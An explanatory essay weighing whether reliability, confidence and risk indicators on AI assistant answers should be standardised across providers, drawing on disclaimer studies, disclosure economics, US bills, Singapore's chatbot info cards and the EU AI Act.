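# Should reliability and risk indicators for AI outputs be standardised across providers?

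## What reliability and risk indicators are, and what users see today

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot answer questions in fluent prose that reads much the same whether the answer is right or wrong. To help readers judge, providers add links to web pages, warnings and occasionally a colour or a percentage. Providers here are the companies that offer these assistants to the public, whether or not they built the underlying model. A reliability indicator is any sign of how likely an answer is to be correct or supported. Each provider chooses its own indicators. Governments could instead require a common set, as they have for hazard symbols on chemicals, but whether they should is disputed.

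Suppose a man with pancreatic cancer asks two AI assistants whether he should avoid fatty food, and both wrongly tell him to avoid it. The first links to three health websites, while the second warns that it can make mistakes. He may well trust the first more. *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (Health Tech World, 2026) reports that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, gave this advice, which specialists called the opposite of the standard recommendation and a possible danger to patients' lives. According to Search Engine Journal, Google replied that many of the disputed health examples were incomplete screenshots, and that as far as it could tell they linked to reputable sources and recommended seeing an expert. If that holds for the cancer answer, it was dangerous even though it included both source links and a caution.

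### Confidence, grounding and risk

A confidence indicator shows the system's level of confidence in an answer as a number, word, colour or symbol, such as "85%" or "high confidence" beneath the answer. A grounding indicator shows whether an identifiable source supports a claim, and its familiar form is the clickable citation. A risk indicator marks a type of answer in which an error could do serious harm, regardless of how likely an error is.

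An answer can do well in one respect and badly in another. For example, an assistant might find a leaflet with an outdated maximum dose for a painkiller and copy the figure exactly. The citation is real and supports the claim, but the dose is wrong. Another assistant might give the dose of a blood thinner with 95% confidence, and its answers at that level might be right 95% of the time. One in twenty of those answers would still be wrong, and a patient who acted on it could bleed to death. The same chance of error matters much less for a film's release year. Some true statements, such as the correct product of two large numbers, deserve high confidence and need no source.

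A confidence figure is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches actual accuracy. Suppose an assistant marks twenty answers "80%". If sixteen are right, the calibration is perfect. If only eleven are right, the accuracy is 55% and the assistant is overconfident. If all twenty are right, it is underconfident, and users waste time on unnecessary checks. A single answer can't show whether the figure is well calibrated, because even with perfect calibration one in five answers marked 80% would be wrong. Calibration has to be measured over many answers, so a person who asks a dozen unrelated questions a week can't realistically check it.

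Indicators also differ in what they describe. An answer-level label applies to one answer, or to one claim within it. System-level disclosure is published information about an assistant as a whole, such as its limits, tests and error rates. The line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", which Inside Telecom's *How to Correct ChatGPT When It's Wrong* quotes, looks like an answer-level label but is a very short system-level disclosure, since it is the same for a pancake recipe and a drug interaction. A provenance label, which some laws already require, marks content as made by AI but doesn't indicate whether it is true. An accurate AI summary of a court ruling and an invented ruling would get the same label.

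### What providers could have in common

A proposal for "common indicators" may cover any of three things: the same words and symbols, the same measurement and thresholds for labelling an answer "high" or "low", and the same compliance checks for all providers.

Standardising an indicator's wording without standardising what it measures can harm users. Suppose two providers use the same green badge reading "high confidence". Provider A shows it only on types of answer that its assistant gets right at least 95% of the time in tests. Provider B shows it whenever the model's own estimate of being right is above 70%. In a hundred answers with the badge, A's users see about five errors and B's users about twenty-five. Someone who moves from A to B and assumes the badge means the same thing may be worse off than if B had designed its own badge, which would at least have raised the question of what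 it meant.

Readers need the definition as much as providers do. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American users of AI tools. Some took a confidence percentage to be the probability that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One interviewee thought high confidence meant the assistant had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. The sample is tiny, but it shows that people can naturally read a figure like "85%" in more than one way.

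Even with common thresholds, each provider would still be assessing itself. If nobody outside Provider B checks its results, B can claim to follow the 95% rule while still awarding badges at 75%. Inspectors, however, can't check a badge until its meaning has been defined. A published definition is of some use even without an inspector, because a journalist or a rival company can test the badges against it.

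### What the main assistants show in late 2026

Citations are the closest thing the big assistants have to a shared indicator, though they don't appear in every answer. They point readers to a source but don't show that anyone has checked the answer against it. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that answers which use web search may include citations, and that a Sources button, "when available", opens the list. It advises users to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer, because citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* adds that ChatGPT may misunderstand a source, mix details from several, misquote, or fill a gap with something plausible.

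The position of these signs on the screen is also unsettled. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* (2026) reported in August that the Sources button had in some cases moved from the foot of the answer into a three-dot menu. OpenAI requires outside developers who build on its search tool to show inline citations "as prominent, clickable links". This rule covers citations in the text, not the Sources button, so the move doesn't contradict it. The rule is a small display standard, written by one provider and binding on everyone who builds on that tool.

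In 2024, Google went further than links by offering a "Double-check response" button in Gemini, which ran the answer's statements through Google Search and coloured them. Green meant that the search had found content likely to be similar to the statement, though not necessarily content that Gemini had used. Orange meant either that the search had found content likely to differ or that it had found nothing relevant, which are very different situations for a reader. A statement stayed uncoloured if there was too little information to evaluate it or if it wasn't a factual claim. The colours are a grounding indicator because they concern agreement with other pages. Yet Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, an entry illustrating the company's own design guidelines, describes them as a visual expression of uncertainty, which is closer to confidence. Ordinary users could surely mix up the two as well, since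 a rival's design team did.

That feature seems to be gone. Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* (October 2026 version) describes a Sources button but no coloured check, and says that some responses have no sources. On risk, Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* tells users not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice, and mentions in-app disclaimers.

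Anthropic takes a similar approach. In *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?*, it warns that Claude can produce quotations that sound authoritative but have no basis in fact. It asks users to scrutinise high-stakes advice, leaving them to decide which advice that is, and to review the pages Claude cites after a web search.

OpenAI and Microsoft have specific notices for health. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, up from 230 million in January, according to OpenAI figures reported in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* describes the service as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* uses nearly the same wording for its service, which is available in preview to American subscribers. It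 adds that Copilot Health prioritises credible health organisations, selected using principles published by the National Academy of Medicine. Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot Health* also promises citations and expert-written answer cards from Harvard Health. These notices are crude risk indicators because they distinguish health from other topics but give the same warning for a question about sunscreen as for one about chest pain.

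Users can also miss a warning that a provider does include. The Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, a reprint of a Guardian investigation, found no disclaimer on AI Overviews when medical advice first appeared. Users had to click "Show more" and scroll to the end to find, in a smaller, lighter font, advice to consult a professional and a warning that AI responses may include mistakes. Google did not deny this, but said the summaries themselves often mention seeking medical attention where appropriate.

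None of these help pages describes a confidence indicator, meaning a number, word or colour that shows how sure the assistant is of a given answer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) for late September to the end of October list credit scores, flashcards, virtual try-ons for clothes and new voices, but no confidence indicator. In *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, OpenAI warns that "Confidence isn't reliability" and that the model may express high confidence in a wrong answer. So the main cue to confidence in ChatGPT is the tone of the prose, which OpenAI itself advises against trusting. Some more specialised tools do display confidence. The design studio Projects by IF lists two in its catalogue, the research assistant Elicit and an experimental search tool from Britain's Office for National Statistics, and cautions that such displays may push responsibility onto users.

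### The decline of medical disclaimers

AI assistants used to include warnings in their answers more often. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models from five developers 500 medical questions of the kind patients type into search engines, putting each question to each model three times. They counted a disclaimer only when the model stated its own limits, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", and not when it only suggested seeing a doctor. The disclaimer rate fell from 26.3% for models from 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. Two of the 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, gave no disclaimers.

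The fall in disclaimers is clear, but the starting point is weak because GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only model from 2022. The researchers ran every test in early 2025, so they compared successive models rather than tracking the same products over time. They also used the developers' programming interfaces, which would not show a fixed disclaimer displayed on an app's screen. For medical images, they report a similar fall, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their own results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave disclaimers on 69% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of the other images. A simple average across the four 2025 models tested on images is roughly 10%.

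Sharma and her colleagues also found that the more accurately a model read the images, the fewer disclaimers it gave. This makes some sense if disclaimers are meant to show confidence, but not if they are meant to show risk, because a missed tumour is as harmful as before. The old disclaimers didn't match the danger very closely either. GPT-3.5 Turbo attached one to 81% of its answers on mental health and to 0.3% of its answers on medication safety and drug interactions.

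Later studies report much higher rates of disclaimers, mostly because they count something different. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis (2026) graded 908 answers that four models gave to real patients' questions in July 2025, on a scale from no disclaimer to urgent advice to seek care. Of these answers, 97% advised consulting a professional. All four models gave more pressing advice for more urgent cases, so the text of the answer served as an answer-level risk indicator. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten assistants in an ordinary browser in November 2025 with questions about back pain. They accepted "please consult a professional doctor" as a disclaimer and found one in 83% of text answers. The share was 28% for answers about medical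 images, but that figure comes from only fifty answers to five deliberately hard cases.

In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) sent mental-health cases to 41 models and collected 35,055 answers. Of these, 85% recommended a professional and 11% included a statement that the model was not a doctor or not qualified. The 11% is not evidence of a recovery from Sharma's 0.97%, because the subject is narrower, the list of models is longer and includes some old ones, and a few models account for much of the total. Qwen 3.5 Plus gave the statement in 91% of its answers, while 21 of the 41 models gave it in fewer than 2%. The wording of the question also seems to matter a great deal. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate on mental health was 81% in the earlier study but never above 24% in this one, whether the question came from a clinician, a relative or the patient.

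Whether users see a disclaimer depends heavily on which model answers. A patient who put these cases to Grok 4.6 would have seen one in 40% of answers, compared with 1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The provider's name is also a poor guide, since Qwen 3.8 Max, from the same developer as the model with 91%, gave patients a disclaimer 4% of the time. Such features are hard to count reliably. When Flathers and his colleagues had pairs of people judge whether an answer encouraged the user to consult a professional, the two agreed on 77% of answers, not far above the agreement expected by chance for such a common feature. The human coders found this encouragement in 74% of the answers in that check, while the AI model that did the full count found it in 85%.

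## The case for mandatory common indicators

Anyone who switches from Qwen 3.5 Plus to Qwen 3.8 Max will see far fewer disclaimers, and could easily conclude that the answers had become safer. A legal requirement for common indicators might prevent this kind of mistake. The strongest argument for such a requirement starts from the premise that people have to decide whether to rely on an AI answer before they can find out whether it is right. Providers attract users by sounding sure, so they have little reason to express doubt. When they do show an indicator, each uses its own scale, so people can't learn what a label means or use it to compare assistants. A common scale would let them do both, and providers would then have to compete on accuracy.

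### Why accuracy may not win customers

Users notice some AI errors quickly, such as code that crashes, but never discover others. A cancer patient who loses weight on an unsuitable diet recommended by a chatbot may blame the cancer. Economists call products "credence goods" when buyers can't judge their quality even after using them, and a lot of AI advice on health and law fits that description.

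In "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. His example was used cars. Suppose half the cars on sale are sound and worth £10,000 to a buyer, and half are lemons worth £4,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, £7,000. If the owners of sound cars want at least £8,000, they won't sell. Buyers then realise that only lemons are left, and the price drops to £4,000. Many people who would have paid £9,000 for a sound car can't get one.

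The analogy with AI is loose, because providers don't withdraw accurate assistants from sale. They are more likely to underinvest in accuracy. Suppose a provider can afford either to cut its assistant's error rate on legal questions from 10% to 5% or to give the assistant a more natural voice. Users will notice the voice within a minute, but most would never know which five answers in every hundred had been corrected. Unless the provider can prove the gain in accuracy, it has a good reason to choose the voice. Akerlof pointed out that brand names and guarantees can ease the problem without any government label. Reputation surely helps to some extent with the big assistants, but users can't tell from it which answers to check.

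The evidence that providers gain from sounding sure is thinner. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement on AI. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, it starts from the claim that AI companies have spent years marketing their products as tools for getting the most reliable answer possible. But the statement targets companies that secretly steer a model away from correct answers, and AI companies' marketing doesn't prove that a more hesitant assistant would lose users. Sharma and her colleagues measured a fall in medical disclaimers, which fits the argument too but could also reflect better models.

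Some users say they want more information about how reliable AI outputs are. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports a survey that asked participants how to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. One in five suggested citing sources consistently, 16% wanted clear warnings about uncertainty, and several asked for a confidence score. A provider that offered these features might therefore please a fair number of customers, which weakens the claim that disclosing uncertainty hurts business.

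### Why providers might disclose voluntarily, and why they often don't

Economic theory also provides a serious objection to a mandate. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, sellers will reveal the quality of their products without any law, through a process economists call unravelling. Suppose four assistants are right 95%, 85%, 75% and 65% of the time. Each provider can publish its true figure at no cost or stay silent, but it can't lie. If all four stay silent, users expect the average, 80%, so the provider of the best assistant gains by publishing. Users now expect 75% from the three silent ones, which gives the provider at 85% a reason to publish. The last two average 70%, so the provider at 75% publishes as well, and everyone can infer that the remaining assistant is the worst.

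Unravelling works only if users treat silence as a bad sign. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game in which one player had private information and could choose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the other players weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback. The informed players predicted this behaviour accurately on average, so withholding bad news was probably a sensible risk. A column on VoxEU, an economic research website, concluded that policymakers should "help customers to understand the sound of silence". A mandate would go further by requiring disclosure.

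The finding about feedback seems relevant to AI, although the game didn't involve it. A programmer who runs a piece of generated code often learns within seconds whether it works. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together may never learn that the answer was wrong, and so may never become suspicious of an assistant that shows no confidence indicator. If the finding does apply to AI, the case for a mandate is stronger for medical advice than for code.

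The theory also assumes that sellers can't lie. That is roughly true of calorie counts, because a rival can have the product tested in a laboratory. It isn't true of an undefined phrase like "high confidence", which no test could prove false. A provider that made its assistant more accurate could advertise this with a "high confidence" badge, but a careless competitor could copy the badge. If the law defined the phrase, the competitor's badge would be a false claim that a regulator could punish. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) warns developers not to present a model's high stated confidence as a calibrated probability unless they have validated it for the specific task and setting, and this warning supports such a definition.

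Governments could define "high confidence" in law without requiring providers to use the term. The "organic" label works this way, with a legal definition that food producers can choose whether to meet. The providers of the best assistants could adopt the label first. If users then assumed the worst about assistants without it, the other providers should follow, a process economists call unravelling. The results of Jin and her colleagues suggest that many users wouldn't assume the worst, and this is the best economic argument for making the display compulsory.

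### What "high confidence" means at 70% and at 95%

The two assistants from the earlier example can have very different error rates behind the same "high confidence" badge, even if both are perfectly calibrated. The lenient assistant's badge starts at 70% and the strict one's at 95%. If every "high" answer sat exactly at the threshold, the lenient assistant would average 30 errors per 100 such answers and the strict one 5, which is the worst case for each. If the answers are instead spread evenly between the threshold and 100%, the average chance of being right is 85% for the lenient assistant and 97.5% for the strict one. The lenient assistant then averages 15 errors per 100 "high" answers, six times the strict one's 2.5.

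A woman who uses both equally, and somehow learns how every answer turned out, would find an average of 17.5 errors in 200 "high" answers. She would infer that "high confidence" means right about 91% of the time. That overstates the lenient assistant's accuracy and understates the strict one's, so she would check the lenient assistant's answers too rarely and the strict one's too often. In practice she would learn much less. If she checked ten "high" answers from the lenient assistant, she would have about a one in five chance of finding no errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the assistants by the usual statistical standard, she would need to check about 80 "high" answers from each.

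Separate thresholds can also make the worse product look better. Suppose two assistants answer the same 1,000 questions. The lenient one marks an answer "high" if it is at least 70% likely to be correct, and the strict one requires 95%. The lenient assistant marks 600 answers "high" and the strict one marks 200, so a shopper who compares the totals picks the lenient one. Now suppose a regulator sets the threshold at 90% for both. If the lenient assistant's 600 answers are spread evenly from 70% to 100%, only 200 still qualify. The strict assistant keeps its 200 and gains those between 90% and 95%, say another 200, for a total of 400. The strict assistant was the better one, but its higher threshold had hidden this. A "high" answer from either now has about a 5% chance of error, so what a user learns from one assistant applies to the other, just as a flame symbol means the same on any brand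 of solvent.

The lenient assistant's provider could then regain its lost badges either by improving its answers, as supporters of a mandate want, or by inflating its confidence estimates. The threshold rewards accuracy only if someone can detect the inflation.

A common minimum also allows error rates to differ between assistants. Most of one assistant's "high" answers might be just over 90% likely to be right, giving nearly 10 errors per 100, while most of another's might be close to 100%, giving almost none. A regulator that wanted the badge to mean the same error rate everywhere would have to set a target for each assistant's "high" answers as a group, such as 95 out of 100 correct in tests.

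Real models also use the same confidence words differently. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) describes a test in which seven models classified 1,097 records of laboratory tests from ChEMBL, a database used in drug research, and reported their confidence. Only two models used "medium". The classifications Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked "medium" disagreed with the reference labels 33% of the time, and those from GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, disagreed every time. The 100% rate could be based on only a few answers, and the reference labels were "silver", meaning less certain than an expert's own. "High" was more consistent, with disagreement of at most 5% in this task and 10% in another, so it may need less standardising than the lower confidence levels.

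### Who is asking for what

The campaigners and legislators below ask for labels about sources, warnings about risk, or rules for the whole product, but none asks for a shared confidence threshold.

The best-known call for standard labels on AI answers comes from the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank. Its report *AI's got news for you* describes AI as an "opaque and at times unreliable interface for news". The press release issued with the report in January, *Revealed* (2026), recommends standardised "nutrition labels" for AI news, to show the public where answers come from and what shapes them. Tobitt's *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (2026) reports that the labels would tell users how an assistant selects its sources and give them more choice over the answers they receive.

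In a small experiment in October and November 2025, IPPR put 100 news queries generated by Claude to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, and analysed more than 2,500 links. ChatGPT used the Guardian as a source in 58% of its answers and never used the BBC. Even Google's own products differed, with AI Overviews using the BBC in 52.5% of answers and Gemini never using it. IPPR attributes such gaps partly to business arrangements, since the Guardian has a licensing deal with OpenAI while the BBC has tried to keep AI companies away from its content. Readers can't see any of this on the screen, so the experiment supports a label about sources, though not one about accuracy, which IPPR didn't measure. IPPR also notes that the sources an assistant cites "can change overnight", so a fixed label would soon be out of date.

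*From Crisis to Renewal* (2026), a policy brief that IPPR's Roa Powell co-wrote for the European think tank Interface, calls more explicitly for mandatory rules. It argues that AI systems "should be required" to explain in standardised ways how they generated their answers, and to cite sources properly. Powell and her co-authors present this as a long-term addition to competition policy, which they consider the faster remedy. Their labels, too, would show which kinds of sources an answer draws on.

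The brief overstates what such a label can do. It says that including and labelling public service media guarantees trustworthy results. Yet it also cites a BBC finding that AI assistants misrepresent news content 45% of the time, and warns that summaries can be inaccurate even when the sources are reliable. A "Source: BBC" label on a garbled summary of a BBC article would be true, but it would probably make readers trust the summary more.

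American legislators have proposed something closer to a common label on individual answers, though it would indicate risk rather than reliability. The *Senior Chatbot Protection Act of 2026*, a bill from US Senators Mark Kelly and Jim Justice, would require chatbots to detect when someone wants personal guidance on a "high-stakes decision", defined as one with significant or potentially irreversible consequences, such as stopping a medicine, drafting a will or moving retirement savings. The chatbot would have to state that it isn't a licensed professional, that the user should verify the information with a suitable person before acting, and that no professional privilege protects the conversation. Despite the bill's title, this would apply to users of all ages. LegiScan's *US SB5117* (2026) records that the bill was introduced on 23 July and referred to the Senate's commerce committee.

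This definition is much more precise than the general health notices that OpenAI and Microsoft use now. It would cover a question about whether to stop taking a blood thinner, but probably not one about which sunscreen to buy. Each provider would still choose its own "reasonable and appropriate" detection method, so two assistants could flag different conversations. Knowing or reckless violations could cost up to $50,000 each, although most first offenders would get 60 days to fix the problem. But the warning would be the same for an assistant that is right 99% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time. It might protect users from both assistants' errors, but it wouldn't help them choose between the two or reward the provider of the more accurate one.

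Another federal proposal, the CHATBOT Act, would ban companies from falsely implying that a licensed professional had verified a chatbot's output, according to the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin. The bill would not require companies to replace this misleading reliability indicator with an accurate one.

State proposals mostly concern the whole product. The New York State Legislature has passed a bill that would require providers to display a conspicuous notice that outputs may be inaccurate. The law firm Alston & Bird dates its final passage to 9 March 2026, and Entertainment Partners' *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Transparency Bill* (2026) reported on 31 July that the governor had yet to act on it. This requirement would do little more than extend ChatGPT's existing caution to all providers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026), which grouped other states' chatbot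 bills in February, found that they focused on telling users that they are talking to a machine.

Consumer groups have likewise focused on other measures. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay developed a model state bill. According to EPIC (2026), the bill requires a clear notice that a chatbot isn't human and prohibits chatbots from claiming to give qualified medical or legal advice. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, describes a version introduced in New Jersey in October. It would treat chatbots as consumer products, and providers could be liable for injuries even if they had taken all reasonable care. The threat of damages might push providers towards accuracy more directly than a badge would, including on errors that no confidence indicator had flagged. But liability would work only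 where victims could trace their injury to an answer, and it wouldn't tell anyone which answers to check before acting on them.

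## The case for standard facts about each system

Governments could require providers to publish the same facts about every assistant, rather than put a label on every answer. Each provider would say what its assistant is for, how often it gets things wrong in tests and what happens to users' conversations. Singapore, the European Union and the United States have each tried a version of this, though only Singapore's is aimed at the chatbots most people use.

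Standard facts about each system are attractive mainly because outsiders can check them. Suppose a provider reports that its assistant answered 910 of 1,000 tax questions correctly. A consumer magazine can put 1,000 similar questions to the same assistant. If the provider reported honestly, the magazine should get a result between 88.5% and 93.5% about 19 times in 20, so a result of 80% would need explaining. The magazine could also test a clearly defined "high confidence" badge, but it would first need to collect many answers that carried the badge.

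Supporters can also argue that answer-level confidence isn't ready for regulation. The main assistants' help pages don't describe a confidence indicator, models use words like "medium" in very different ways, and it is uncertain whether one system's confidence can be compared with another's. A law requiring a common badge now might lock in a poor measure.

Singapore's regulator adds that providers know their own users best. Passengers who ask an airline's chatbot about baggage need different warnings from teenagers who confide in an AI companion. That is surely right, but it is an awkward argument for a common standard, because if each provider decides what its users need to know, two providers may publish different facts, and nobody can compare them.

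### Singapore's info card

In July 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published voluntary guidelines that ask providers to give each public chatbot an "info card", which can be a document, a web page or a pop-up. According to The Star's *AI chatbot providers urged to display ‘info cards’* (2026), the minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, likened the card to a medicine label because it gathers information that is now scattered into one place. The guidelines cover general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, companion apps such as Replika, and customer-service bots. They don't cover tools that a company uses only internally.

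The card covers four questions that IMDA drew from interviews with local users: what the chatbot can and can't do, how reliable and safe it is, what happens to users' data, and how to report a problem. IMDA "strongly" encourages providers to make at least one substantive disclosure under each, meaning a concrete statement that users can act on rather than an assurance like "We take safety seriously". For example, a provider could state that the chatbot can make factual errors and that users should verify its answers before important decisions.

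The minimum on reliability is so low that OpenAI could meet it with little more than the one-line caution ChatGPT already displays. IMDA also wants users to see a safety statement and a link to the card when they first open a chatbot, but its example of a good safety statement is a similar warning that the chatbot can make mistakes. After that, an information icon that links to the card is enough.

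An annex suggests fuller, optional disclosures. In the most useful one here, a provider could state whether its chatbot recognises high-risk questions about health, law and finance and responds to them differently, for example with a disclaimer or a referral to a professional. Models differ so widely in how often they give disclaimers that, without this disclosure, a user can't tell whether a missing warning means anything. A provider could also use the card to define a "high confidence" badge, so disclosures about a system can support labels on individual answers as well as replace them.

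IMDA also asks in the annex how providers know that their safeguards work, but states that they "need not publish numerical scores". They can describe their testing in words or give an assurance statement instead. The exemption covers both filters for harmful content and measures in specialist chatbots to improve accuracy or reduce hallucinations. On accuracy more generally, the annex suggests "clear statements" about when and how the chatbot may be wrong, but does not suggest giving an error rate.

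IMDA shows this restraint because it wants the effort of producing information to be in proportion to its use, and it doesn't expect companies to reveal trade secrets. Many providers also build on another company's model, and IMDA doesn't ask them to vouch for tests they can't verify. It considers universal safety thresholds impractical because risks differ widely between chatbots. An error rate of 5% might be tolerable for a bot that tracks food deliveries but alarming for one that discusses insulin. That is a reason not to set a common pass mark, but it isn't a reason for two chatbots that do the same job to report their error rates differently.

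Suppose two banks offer chatbots that answer mortgage questions. One chatbot gets 4% of its answers wrong and the other gets 20% wrong. Both banks can meet the minimum by writing that the chatbot may give incorrect figures and that customers should speak to an adviser before signing anything. A customer who reads both cards carefully will not learn that one chatbot is wrong five times as often as the other.

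The cards should work better for data. A bank either trains its AI on customers' conversations or it doesn't, so readers can compare banks' answers without a common test. But the minimum is only one disclosure per question, so one bank might disclose this while another says only how long it keeps the conversations. IMDA says that its guidelines "begin to standardise how information is shared with the public", which is fair, since they standardise the headings but let each provider decide what to write under them.

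The provider also largely decides when to update the card. IMDA wants a card by launch, an update whenever a change meaningfully affects users, and a periodic review, perhaps yearly. A minor model upgrade may not need an update if it brings no significant change in capabilities or safeguards. One card can also cover a family of related chatbots if it highlights the key differences. Those conditions matter because disclaimer rates can differ sharply even between models from the same developer, as they did between the two Qwen models. A provider that didn't test for this could easily treat a switch from one to the other as minor.

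Large companies seem willing to take part. The Straits Times' *New transparency guidelines for GenAI chatbots* reports that Google, Meta, Singapore Airlines and the banks DBS and OCBC will introduce cards within 12 months. This is encouraging, though companies have little reason to resist a scheme that lets them choose what to disclose. When an MP asked in September whether the government would make baseline disclosures mandatory for sensitive uses such as healthcare, Teo's ministry, MDDI (2026), made no commitment. It said it would consider how companies deploy the technology, what harms may arise and how well existing measures work.

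### Company labels and an international standard

Companies had already experimented with similar labels. In 2023 Twilio, an American company that sells communications software, introduced "AI Nutrition Facts" for its products. These labels include the underlying model, whether it learns from customers' data and whether a human is involved. They suit business customers who worry about confidentiality, but they don't give a measured error rate that customers could compare with a competitor's.

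ISO/IEC 12792, a voluntary international standard published in 2025, provides a taxonomy of the information that organisations might disclose about an AI system, so that developers, buyers and regulators can use the same terms for the same things. That would help anyone turning Singapore's four questions into a detailed form. The standard doesn't set a minimum accuracy or a common test, so two providers could follow it and still publish figures that can't be compared.

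### Accuracy figures under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act does require figures, but only for the systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applications. The figures go to "deployers", the Act's word for organisations that use a system, such as the employer. (IMDA uses the same word for the company that offers the chatbot.) According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for a high-risk system must state the level of accuracy the deployer can expect, the metrics used to measure it and any known circumstances that could affect it. They must also cover foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and, "when appropriate", how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

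This is much closer to a standard than Singapore's card, but it leaves the choice of metric open. Article 15 of the Act requires providers to declare their accuracy metrics, while the Commission need only "encourage" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The choice of metric can change which system looks better. Suppose 50 people in a group of 1,000 have a disease. A worthless screening tool that declares everyone healthy is right about 950 people, so it is 95% accurate. A second tool finds 45 of the 50 patients but also raises a false alarm for 95 healthy people. It is right about 900 people, so it is only 90% accurate, even though it is the better tool.

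The worthless tool would presumably fail the Act's separate requirement that accuracy be "appropriate", but less extreme cases would be harder to catch. One provider could advertise overall accuracy and another the share of patients found, each choosing the figure that makes its product look best, and both could comply.

The Act wouldn't give most chatbot users these figures anyway. It classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, so a general assistant doesn't usually become high-risk when somebody asks it about chest pain. And the instructions are for the organisation that uses the system, not for the patient or job applicant it is used on.

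These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but nine days before that the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys. Lawmakers explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their national authorities. The EU had decided in 2024 that providers must declare their systems' accuracy, but two years later it still lacked the standards to help them comply. A law requiring a common confidence badge would probably face similar delays.

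The Omnibus also took a smaller step away from uniformity by removing the Commission's power to impose a common template for monitoring high-risk systems after they go on sale. It asked the Commission to publish a voluntary template by September 2027 instead. The stated aim was to give providers flexibility, which may well reduce their costs but also makes their reports harder to compare.

### Labels for origin

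The EU's rules for ordinary chatbots already apply, but they concern whether AI is involved, not whether it is right. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, audio and video, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Organisations that publish deepfakes, or unreviewed AI text on matters of public interest, must label them visibly. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

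Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the notice has to convey only that the other party isn't human. The Commission says that knowing this will help people "calibrate their trust in the content". One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, including health, legal and financial advice. A patient might therefore read several times in one conversation that she is talking to a machine and still not know how often it is wrong about medicines. The Commission also warns against "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring notices that appear too often.

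A provenance label is a poor guide to truth even when everyone follows the rules. A news website must label an AI-written flood warning that it publishes automatically, even if the warning is correct. It doesn't have to label an AI-written article about vaccines if a qualified editor has reviewed it and the publisher takes legal responsibility for it, even if the editor missed a serious mistake. The absence of a label doesn't prove that a human wrote something either. Friedman (2026), in *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling*, tells designers that the vast majority of AI-assisted work falls outside the labelling duty.

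The think tank Interface raised this problem before the Commission finished its guidelines. Its *Contribution to the European Commission’s consultation on the draft guidelines* (2026) objects that harmless content gets the same label as a potentially misleading deepfake. It calls disclosure necessary but not sufficient for trust, and cites an experiment in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Interface still supports the labels, but wanted the Commission to acknowledge their limits.

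Europe now has a common symbol for AI content. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drew up with more than 187 participants, includes an EU icon in three variants. CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* lists these as a basic icon, an icon for fully AI-generated content and an icon for content that AI partly modified. In the Commission's user tests, people recognised the basic icon better when it appeared with a word such as "modified". Both the code and the icon are voluntary, and using the icon doesn't prove that a publisher has complied with the law.

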